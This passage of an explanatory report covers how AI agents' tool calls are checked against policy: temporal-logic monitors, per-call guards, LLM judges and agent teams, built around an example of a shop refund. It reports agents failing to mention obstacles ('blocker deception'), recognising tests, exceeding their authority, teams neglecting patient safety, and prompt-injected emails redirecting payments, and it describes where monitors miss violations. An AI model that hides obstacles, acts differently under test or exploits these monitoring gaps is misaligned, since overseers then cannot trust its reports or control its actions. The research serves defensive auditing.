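| Check before change | kept | broken if the sub-agent is a separate agent, otherwise kept | who delegated the change, and what the check covered |
| Tell of refusals | no breach can ever show | depends on the chat | the messages to Ann |
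| Vouchers | cannot be broken | cannot be broken | the rules in force at 14:09 |

The service agent paid Ann €140 for order 71 in two payments, without approval. If the payments were two refunds, neither exceeded the €100 limit, but there was one refund too many. If they were two parts of a single refund, that refund exceeded the limit. The agent broke one of the two rules either way, but the record doesn't show which. Applying the rules to agents and occasions instead of acts doesn't remove the difficulty, because the auditor must then decide whether an occasion is a turn or a case. The shop could settle the matter by numbering each refund and putting that number on every payment that belongs to it.

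The limit on refunds per order needs two variables for agents, because it forbids a second refund even if a different agent makes it. The rule generalises first over orders. To check it for order 71, the auditor needs every refund on that order, including any that a human employee made last week.

If a supervisor had approved the €140, the record would have to show exactly what she approved. Zhao and colleagues argue that an approval must specify the arguments of the action, and that somebody other than the agent must record it. In their main example, an agent emails a document to the press after a user clicks "confirm" in the agent's own chat window. The firm's policy requires an approval from a separate server, which has none, so the email violates the policy. For Ann's refund, the approval should name order 71 and the amount, and the shop should keep it in a log that the service agent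 can't write to.

If the rule about identity checks ranges over acts, it requires only that some check come before the change, and the check at 14:01 did. If it ranges over agents, the formula requires whoever changes the account to have made the check, and the sub-agent made none. Most shops would accept a check by either agent, and the formula then needs a second variable, as in the rule about orders. But a shop that doesn't trust what one agent reports to another may want the stricter version. The auditor also has to know what the check covered. Shipped Suite's *How does AI verifies customer identity* describes an agent that can verify a customer for the whole account or for only one order. If the service agent had verified Ann only for order 71, the check would not have covered her address.

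The supervisor refused Ann's refund for the chair at 14:08. If the duty to tell her ranges over acts, it has no deadline, and a message sent after the case closes could fulfil it. If it ranges over agents and occasions, it lasts only as long as the case, so the service agent had until 14:10. The agent's chat replies aren't tool calls, so their absence from the record doesn't prove that it failed to tell her. Zhao and colleagues call a claim "undecidable" when a necessary record is missing. Unlike a claim that is "not yet settled", an undecidable one can't be resolved by waiting, so the auditor has to get the chat from somewhere else. If the agent wrote only "Here is a voucher for €10" in the chat, it broke the rule.

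Nobody can break the permission to offer a voucher, but it still matters in a system like that of Joshi and colleagues, which blocks any act that no rule expressly permits. The absence of a prohibition, which von Wright calls weak permission, isn't enough for an agent to act in such a system. If the shop withdrew the permission at noon, the voucher at 14:09 was forbidden, but the entry alone wouldn't show this. Their system therefore stores, with each decision, a code identifying the version of the rulebook in force.

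## How well do existing checks on AI agents' tool calls work?

Researchers have built programs that check whether AI agents follow rules like the shop's. These programs can miss violations or flag agents that complied. How often they make either error depends a good deal on whether they examine one tool call at a time or the whole run, meaning everything an agent does on one task.

### How often do agents keep to a policy?

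*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) tested eight models on 648 tasks in which an agent might exceed its authority, giving each model four attempts at each task. An attempt counted as clean if the agent finished the task and none of its calls matched a list of violations for that task. On average, 33.7% of the attempts at a task were clean. At least one attempt was clean on 86% of the tasks, so most of them could be completed within the rules. There were only 35 tasks that agents completed but never without breaking a rule. The 33.7% figure is not a compliance rate, because attempts that failed without breaking a rule also lower it.

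The best-known benchmark of this sort, τ-bench, gives an agent the written policy of an airline or a shop and has it deal with customers. The policy requires the agent to get the customer's confirmation before it changes anything. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, searched 1,980 recorded runs by two older models for such confirmations. The agent changed something in 88.7% of the runs, but the customer explicitly gave permission beforehand in only 52.5%. The search looked for typical phrases of consent, so it may have missed customers who agreed in unusual words. The difference of 36 percentage points is therefore an upper estimate of how often the confirmation was missing.

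Neither benchmark separates bans from rules about order or number, but *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) does, using twelve types of procedure at five levels of difficulty. Its tools perform simple arithmetic and have names like "tool a", so the main challenge is calling them in the correct sequence. Seven models from the Gemma, Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi families each completed 360 runs, and a program checked every run against the rules for its procedure. The table shows the share of checks that the worst and best models passed.

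| Type of rule | Worst model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Take the right branch and avoid forbidden ones | 65.2% | 100% |
| Use the arguments given in the instructions | 74.1% | 100% |
| Make all calls in the right overall order | 11.1% | 68.6% |
| Keep paired or repeated calls in order | 14.4% | 80.5% |
| Make the required number of calls | 86.4% | 98.3% |
| Use exactly the right arguments, including computed ones | 68.1% | 99.6% |

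Every model did worst on overall order. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached the correct answer in 94.4% of its runs but passed only 15.3% of the checks on overall order. Elkoussy and Perez report that models often made several calls in parallel when the procedure required them one after another. Some of these failures may be harmless, depending on the reason for the rule. If two sums can be done in either order, doing them in parallel does no harm, but an agent that changes Ann's address at the same time as it checks her identity defeats the purpose of the check.

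The good results on counting also need careful interpretation, because each arithmetic call is plainly one act and the program never has to determine whether two payments make up one refund.

### Checking each call before it runs

The simplest checks determine whether a call that the agent proposes goes through. In *AgentSpec* (2025), a rule consists of a triggering event, a condition and a response. The shop's rule about large refunds could have a call to the refund tool as its trigger, "more than €100" as its condition and "ask a supervisor first" as its response. *AgentSpec* applies such rules to agents that run code, control robots or drive cars.

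*Progent* (2025) restricts the arguments an agent may give each tool. Its rules allow or forbid a tool under certain conditions and can specify what happens when Progent blocks a call. A language model can write these rules from the user's request and revise them when a tool returns new information. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that people make mistakes when they write such rules by hand, but that revising them automatically depends on the model ignoring malicious instructions in a tool's output.

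These rules range over individual calls. In principle, that is enough to enforce a ban, because stopping every forbidden call prevents every forbidden act. In practice, the program must first determine what kind of act a call is, and many of its errors occur at this step.

Kekatos and colleagues measured such errors, although they had set out to test rules about sequences. They wrote five general rules, each requiring an approval before a certain kind of risky act: deleting something, switching off a protection, paying, sending data out, or operating a device. The rule for deletions is

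□∀a(destructive(a) → ◆approved(a))

where the black diamond means "at some earlier time". The variable a looks like a variable for acts. In their worked example, however, its value is the number of the whole run, so approval for one deletion would cover every later deletion in that run.

They applied the rules to recorded runs from three collections. AgentDojo contains ordinary runs and runs in which someone planted instructions in an email or other text the agent reads. STAC contains chains of harmless-looking calls that end in a harmful one. R-Judge contains records that people have labelled safe or unsafe. The AgentDojo figures below are for GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

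| Collection | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, all settings | 70.1% | 29.3% |
| AgentDojo, banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| AgentDojo, travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |
| STAC | 71.8% | none in the collection |
| R-Judge | 23.6% | 16.3% |

No AgentDojo run contains an approval, so the condition "unless approved earlier" never applied, and the rules flagged every call of a risky kind. They worked as an act-by-act check, and a list of forbidden keywords would have given the same results. In banking, both the user and the attacker want to pay people. A check based only on the kind of act can't distinguish the two, so it catches nearly all the attacks but also flags most of the legitimate work. The figure for R-Judge is low because most of its unsafe records involve bad advice or leaked private information, where the harm lies in the wording rather than in the kind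 of call.

The program identified the kind of act from keywords in the tool's name. An early version treated the letters "ack" as a sign of approval, so it wrongly matched unrelated Slack tools. This and a similar mistake lowered the share of attacks the program caught from 70.1% to 61.6%. The keyword classifications exactly matched hand-assigned labels for 47 of 54 tool names.

Sometimes a tool call's name and arguments don't contain the fact that decides whether the call is allowed. Suppose an agent emails a contract to a colleague who left the project yesterday. Nothing in the request, the address or the contract shows that the colleague may no longer see it. Wu and Gong (2026) collected such cases in eight categories in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*. Their checking program keeps a map of the organisation's people, files and permissions, works out how the proposed call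 would change it, and allows the call, blocks it or asks for clarification. Labelling the cases was hard even for the people who prepared the test. Reviewers changed 32 of the original labels after reading all 600 runs by five models.

### Checking the whole sequence

When an earlier call affects whether a later one is allowed, the check needs a rule about the sequence. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that most researchers in this field write such rules in temporal logic, the logic of words like "always" and "until". Elkoussy and Perez give the example

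G(search → F cite)

which means that every search must eventually be followed by a citation. G stands for "always" and F for "eventually", not "forbidden". In their language, "every" and "some" range over values that occur in the record, such as file names, and the program substitutes each value in turn. One can therefore require that an agent close every file it opens, with a variable for files and none for acts of opening. An agent that opens the same file twice and closes it once, at the end, complies.

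Kekatos and colleagues show what a rule about history can add. In two of the banking runs, the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the first run, it pays a supplier who appears in the transactions. In the second, it pays an account number that appears only in the text of an email from an attacker. The kinds and order of the calls are the same, so the researchers replaced the general rule about payments with a ban on paying anyone who had not already appeared as a sender or recipient in the account data:

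□∀p(transfer(p) → ◆known payee(p))

The new payment rule reduced the share of harmless banking runs flagged from 44% to 24%, while the share of attacks caught fell from 79.2% to 70%. The size of the improvement is uncertain because there were only 25 harmless runs. But among 700 harmless banking runs by various models, the new rule removed 75 false alarms. It couldn't add any, because it flags only payments that the general rule also flags. A similar rule about email recipients reduced false alarms from 15.2% to 10.9% and detections from 42.5% to 39.2%.

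Many rules about history can't be tested on these collections. In AgentDojo, the user sends one message and the agent then works alone, so the user can't approve anything along the way. None of the three collections records when calls were made, so Kekatos and colleagues wrote their own logs to demonstrate rules with time limits. Under one rule, an export of data is allowed 12 hours after the person consented but forbidden 48 hours after. Another rule forbids operating a device three times within six hours. The monitor gave the right verdicts, but logs written for a demonstration can't show how often it would err in use.

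The rule about the device counts acts and is easy to write because the limit is small. Basic temporal logic is poorly suited to large numbers. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for checking facts, points out that this logic has no arithmetic, so it can't directly express a limit on a rate over a moving period. For example, a shop that wants fewer than 2% of each week's refunds to lack a receipt needs a language that can add and divide.

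Rules about order also cause false alarms when there is more than one acceptable order. *trajectory-judge* (2026) tested a program with eight rules on runs with six types of fault. The program caught every fault of four types and none of the other two. An extra rule that prescribed the sequence of tools then caught all 50 cases in which an agent had used the wrong tool, without flagging any of the clean runs. But it also flagged 27 of 47 runs in which the agent had passed the test's own check, presumably because these agents had reached an acceptable result by a different route. The rule forbade more than intended because it described one good way of doing the task instead of what was wrong with the bad ways.

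A different approach translates the policy into constraints for a solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. Elkoussy and Perez mention a system by Winston and colleagues that works this way, and another by Palumbo and colleagues that uses database queries to track what several agents have done.

Stopping a bad sequence is harder than finding one. Elkoussy and Perez tested two interventions. The milder one blocks a call that breaks a rule and warns the agent, but lets the call through if the agent repeats it. This raised the compliance scores of five models, in one case from 0.60 to 0.87, and slightly lowered those of two others. The stricter one ends the run after three violations of the same rule. Three of the seven models scored lower with it than with no intervention, because a stopped agent can't complete the remaining steps. The damage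 may be worse in real work, for example if an agent is stopped after cancelling a customer's old booking but before making the new one.

### Language models as judges

A company can also leave its policy in ordinary language and use a language model to judge whether an agent complied. Nobody then has to decide in advance what the rule ranges over. Whether two payments count as one refund is decided case by case, usually implicitly, as part of the model's judgment.

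*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) tested such judges on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench in which the customer can also act on the shared system. It compared them with the benchmark's own scoring and with checks at the point where an agent commits a change. On whether the agent had followed the policy, the evaluators' weighted agreement with human labels ranged from 0.595 to 0.672, below the 0.688 that labelling every run "compliant" would have scored. Giving the strongest judge the policy document lowered its agreement to 0.460.

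The human annotators themselves agreed with one another on only 65% to 74% of the cases, and their labels converged only after the researchers told them to consider nothing but outcomes. This suggests that the policies are part of the problem. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) likewise argues that what looks like an agent's error can be an ambiguity in the policy. If a shop's policy says "one refund per order" but doesn't explain what counts as one refund, two careful people can reach different verdicts on Ann's case, and a judge can't agree with both.

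In *PROBE* (2026), almost all of the judge's errors were false alarms. People found violations in 42 of 207 cases, and the judge missed only four of them. But it also flagged 121 of the 165 cases that people considered compliant, so three out of four of its alarms were false. The researchers had used the judge's verdicts to train a second model to look for violations, and that model learned to produce situations that the judge would flag. During training, the number of times the judge reported a violation of one rule, that an agent must get confirmation before it changes something, rose from 133 to 302. A simple program that looked for unconfirmed changes found none in any of these cases.

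How much of the record a judge sees also affects which faults it can find. *trajectory-judge* compares judges that see only the agent's final reply with judges that review every step. A judge that sees only the reply can't detect a fault that leaves the reply unchanged. For example, it will pass an agent that skips an identity check and then correctly reports that it has changed the address.

Having a judge examine each call separately gives it more to go on, but also more chances to be wrong. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) describes a guard that must quote the relevant clause of the policy and the evidence for each finding. It reviewed 1,709 calls from 114 runs, or about 15 per run. If the guard wrongly flags a harmless call with probability p, and its errors are independent, the probability that it wrongly flags a harmless run of n calls is

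1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If errors were independent, a check with a 1% false-alarm rate per call would raise at least one false alarm in 14% of 15-call runs, and a check with a 5% rate would do so in 54%. The real figures are probably somewhat lower, because calls in the same run resemble each other and their errors tend to occur together. Still, a false-alarm rate that is very good for single calls may be unusable for long tasks. The same applies to any check on single calls whose errors are partly random, whether or not it uses a language model.

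### Obstacles that agents don't mention

The methods that check sequences of tool calls can find some omissions, but often late. If a rule requires that something eventually happen, Elkoussy and Perez's program checks it only after the run ends.

Recent models have become worse at one duty of this kind. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the models performed about as well as their predecessor on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles to their work, such as a missing file. Additional instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls the problem "blocker deception", though a user who isn't told about the missing file is misled whether or not the model has anything like an intention to deceive.

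In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) is less reassured by the stable scores on the other tests. He expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, and notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. If a model reports obstacles more carefully when it recognises a test, it will omit them more often in real work than the tests suggest.

The duty to mention obstacles resembles the shop's duty to tell customers about refusals:

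∀x(obstacle(x) → O∃y(y tells the user of x))

Here x and y range over events in the run. The natural deadline is the agent's final report, so one can check the rule as soon as the report is written. Errors are easy to find, because a failed attempt to open a file usually leaves one in the record, but checking whether the agent disclosed them requires reading the report. Some errors are also not worth mentioning. If the agent finds the file in another folder a moment later, the user does not need to know about the failed attempt, and a rule that required a mention of every error would fill the report with trivia. A simpler program could list the errors, and a language model could judge whether each one mattered and whether the report covers it.

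### Duties addressed to a team

Companies increasingly let several agents work on one task. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu et al., 2026) found that such teams met business goals better than single agents but followed standards of conduct less closely. Agents focused on their own parts of the task and lost sight of constraints on the whole. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) investigated why.

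In the main experiment, agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. The two goals were incompatible, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27, at $4,000 each. Each patient sent home cost $500, so the average could not fall below $1,445. The agents had to choose which goal to sacrifice, and missing a case meant that the patient died.

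The researchers compared one agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers who each wrote one part of the program. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The difference was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and about one point for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a second experiment, in which agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or even from tests of the same team on a different task.

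Teams ran the finished program on real data less often than single agents did, so they discovered less often that it was missing sick patients. When a programmer on a team did discover this, it was less likely than a single agent to try to fix the fault, which might be in a part assigned to another programmer. These three differences explain most of the gap in scores. Averaged across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but only four points higher when the researchers compared runs that matched on whether anyone had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it. The explanation was weaker for the news recommender and held consistently for only one model.

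The result bears on where the quantifier over agents belongs. With the friends and the restaurant bill, somebody had to pay, but no one in particular. The ordinary team was in the same position, as each programmer had a duty to write its own part and the duty to make the whole program safe fell on the team:

O∃a[make the program safe](a,o)

The researchers gave the duty to everyone, with ∀a in front of O, by telling each programmer that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole and should fix any fault it saw. This did not reliably help, and neither did mutual reviews, even with instructions to look for dangers. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with permission to change any part, raised the score by an average of 26 points over the ordinary team, though the gain varied across models. Adding a document in which the manager set out the safety requirements raised the gain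 to 32 points, and this combination was the most reliable. The document seems to work differently from the appointment. It didn't lead agents to test more, but it probably made them more cautious in writing their own parts.

So a duty that every agent has works less well than a duty that only one has, at least with these models, all from Anthropic. Deontic logic doesn't predict this, since ∀aO[fix faults](a,o) implies everything that the same formula for one named agent implies. The agents behave differently when they know, or can assume, that others have the same duty.

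Whether a rule assigns a duty to a team or to one agent also affects what an auditor can find. If the rule requires the team to test the program and nobody does, she can establish from the whole record that the team failed in its duty, but not which agent failed. If the rule makes a safety lead responsible for the test, she can attribute the omission to that agent.

### When is a check of each call enough?

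Checking each tool call separately is enough to enforce some rules. One example is "Never delete a customer's account." If only one tool can delete accounts, and every call to it passes through the checking program, the program can enforce the ban without knowing what happened earlier. Such a rule is easy to write and audit. If the shop can undo an action, such as a change of address, a missed violation does little harm as long as somebody notices it later. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* recommends extending this approach by turning the clauses of a policy into tests that a program can apply to individual events, and setting aside the clauses that need interpretation.

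A company can also redesign its tools so that one call contains what the check needs. If the refund tool requires the number of a supervisor's approval and looks up what that approval covers, the order of the steps no longer needs a separate rule. Redesigned tools can also prevent some omissions. The shop could have its "close case" tool block closure until the customer has been told about any refusal. The duty to tell her then becomes a ban on closing the case too early, and the check has a call to examine. The tool still needs access to the earlier messages in the case, and the check never runs if the agent abandons the case without trying to close it.

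The case against relying on single calls is strongest when an action can't be undone. Among the successful AgentDojo attacks, the five general rules raised an alarm before the final harmful call in 52.4%, only at that call in 17.7%, and never in 29.9%. An alarm at the final call is early enough if the program can hold the call back, but a company that only reads the alarms afterwards is too late to prevent the harm.

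A single tool call rarely breaks many of the rules about where data may go. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) says this of rules in general, which is too strong for a shop with a ban on deletions, since one call can break that ban. But suppose an agent moves a confidential file into a folder, and later shares a larger folder that contains the first one. Each call may be harmless by itself, and the call that shares the folder doesn't mention the file. To find the breach, a program has to know what each folder contained at the time, through any number of nested folders. The paper shows that such containment rules can't in general be reduced to first-order temporal rules of the kind used for payees, so its monitor checks where things are separately from the order of events and the meaning of texts.
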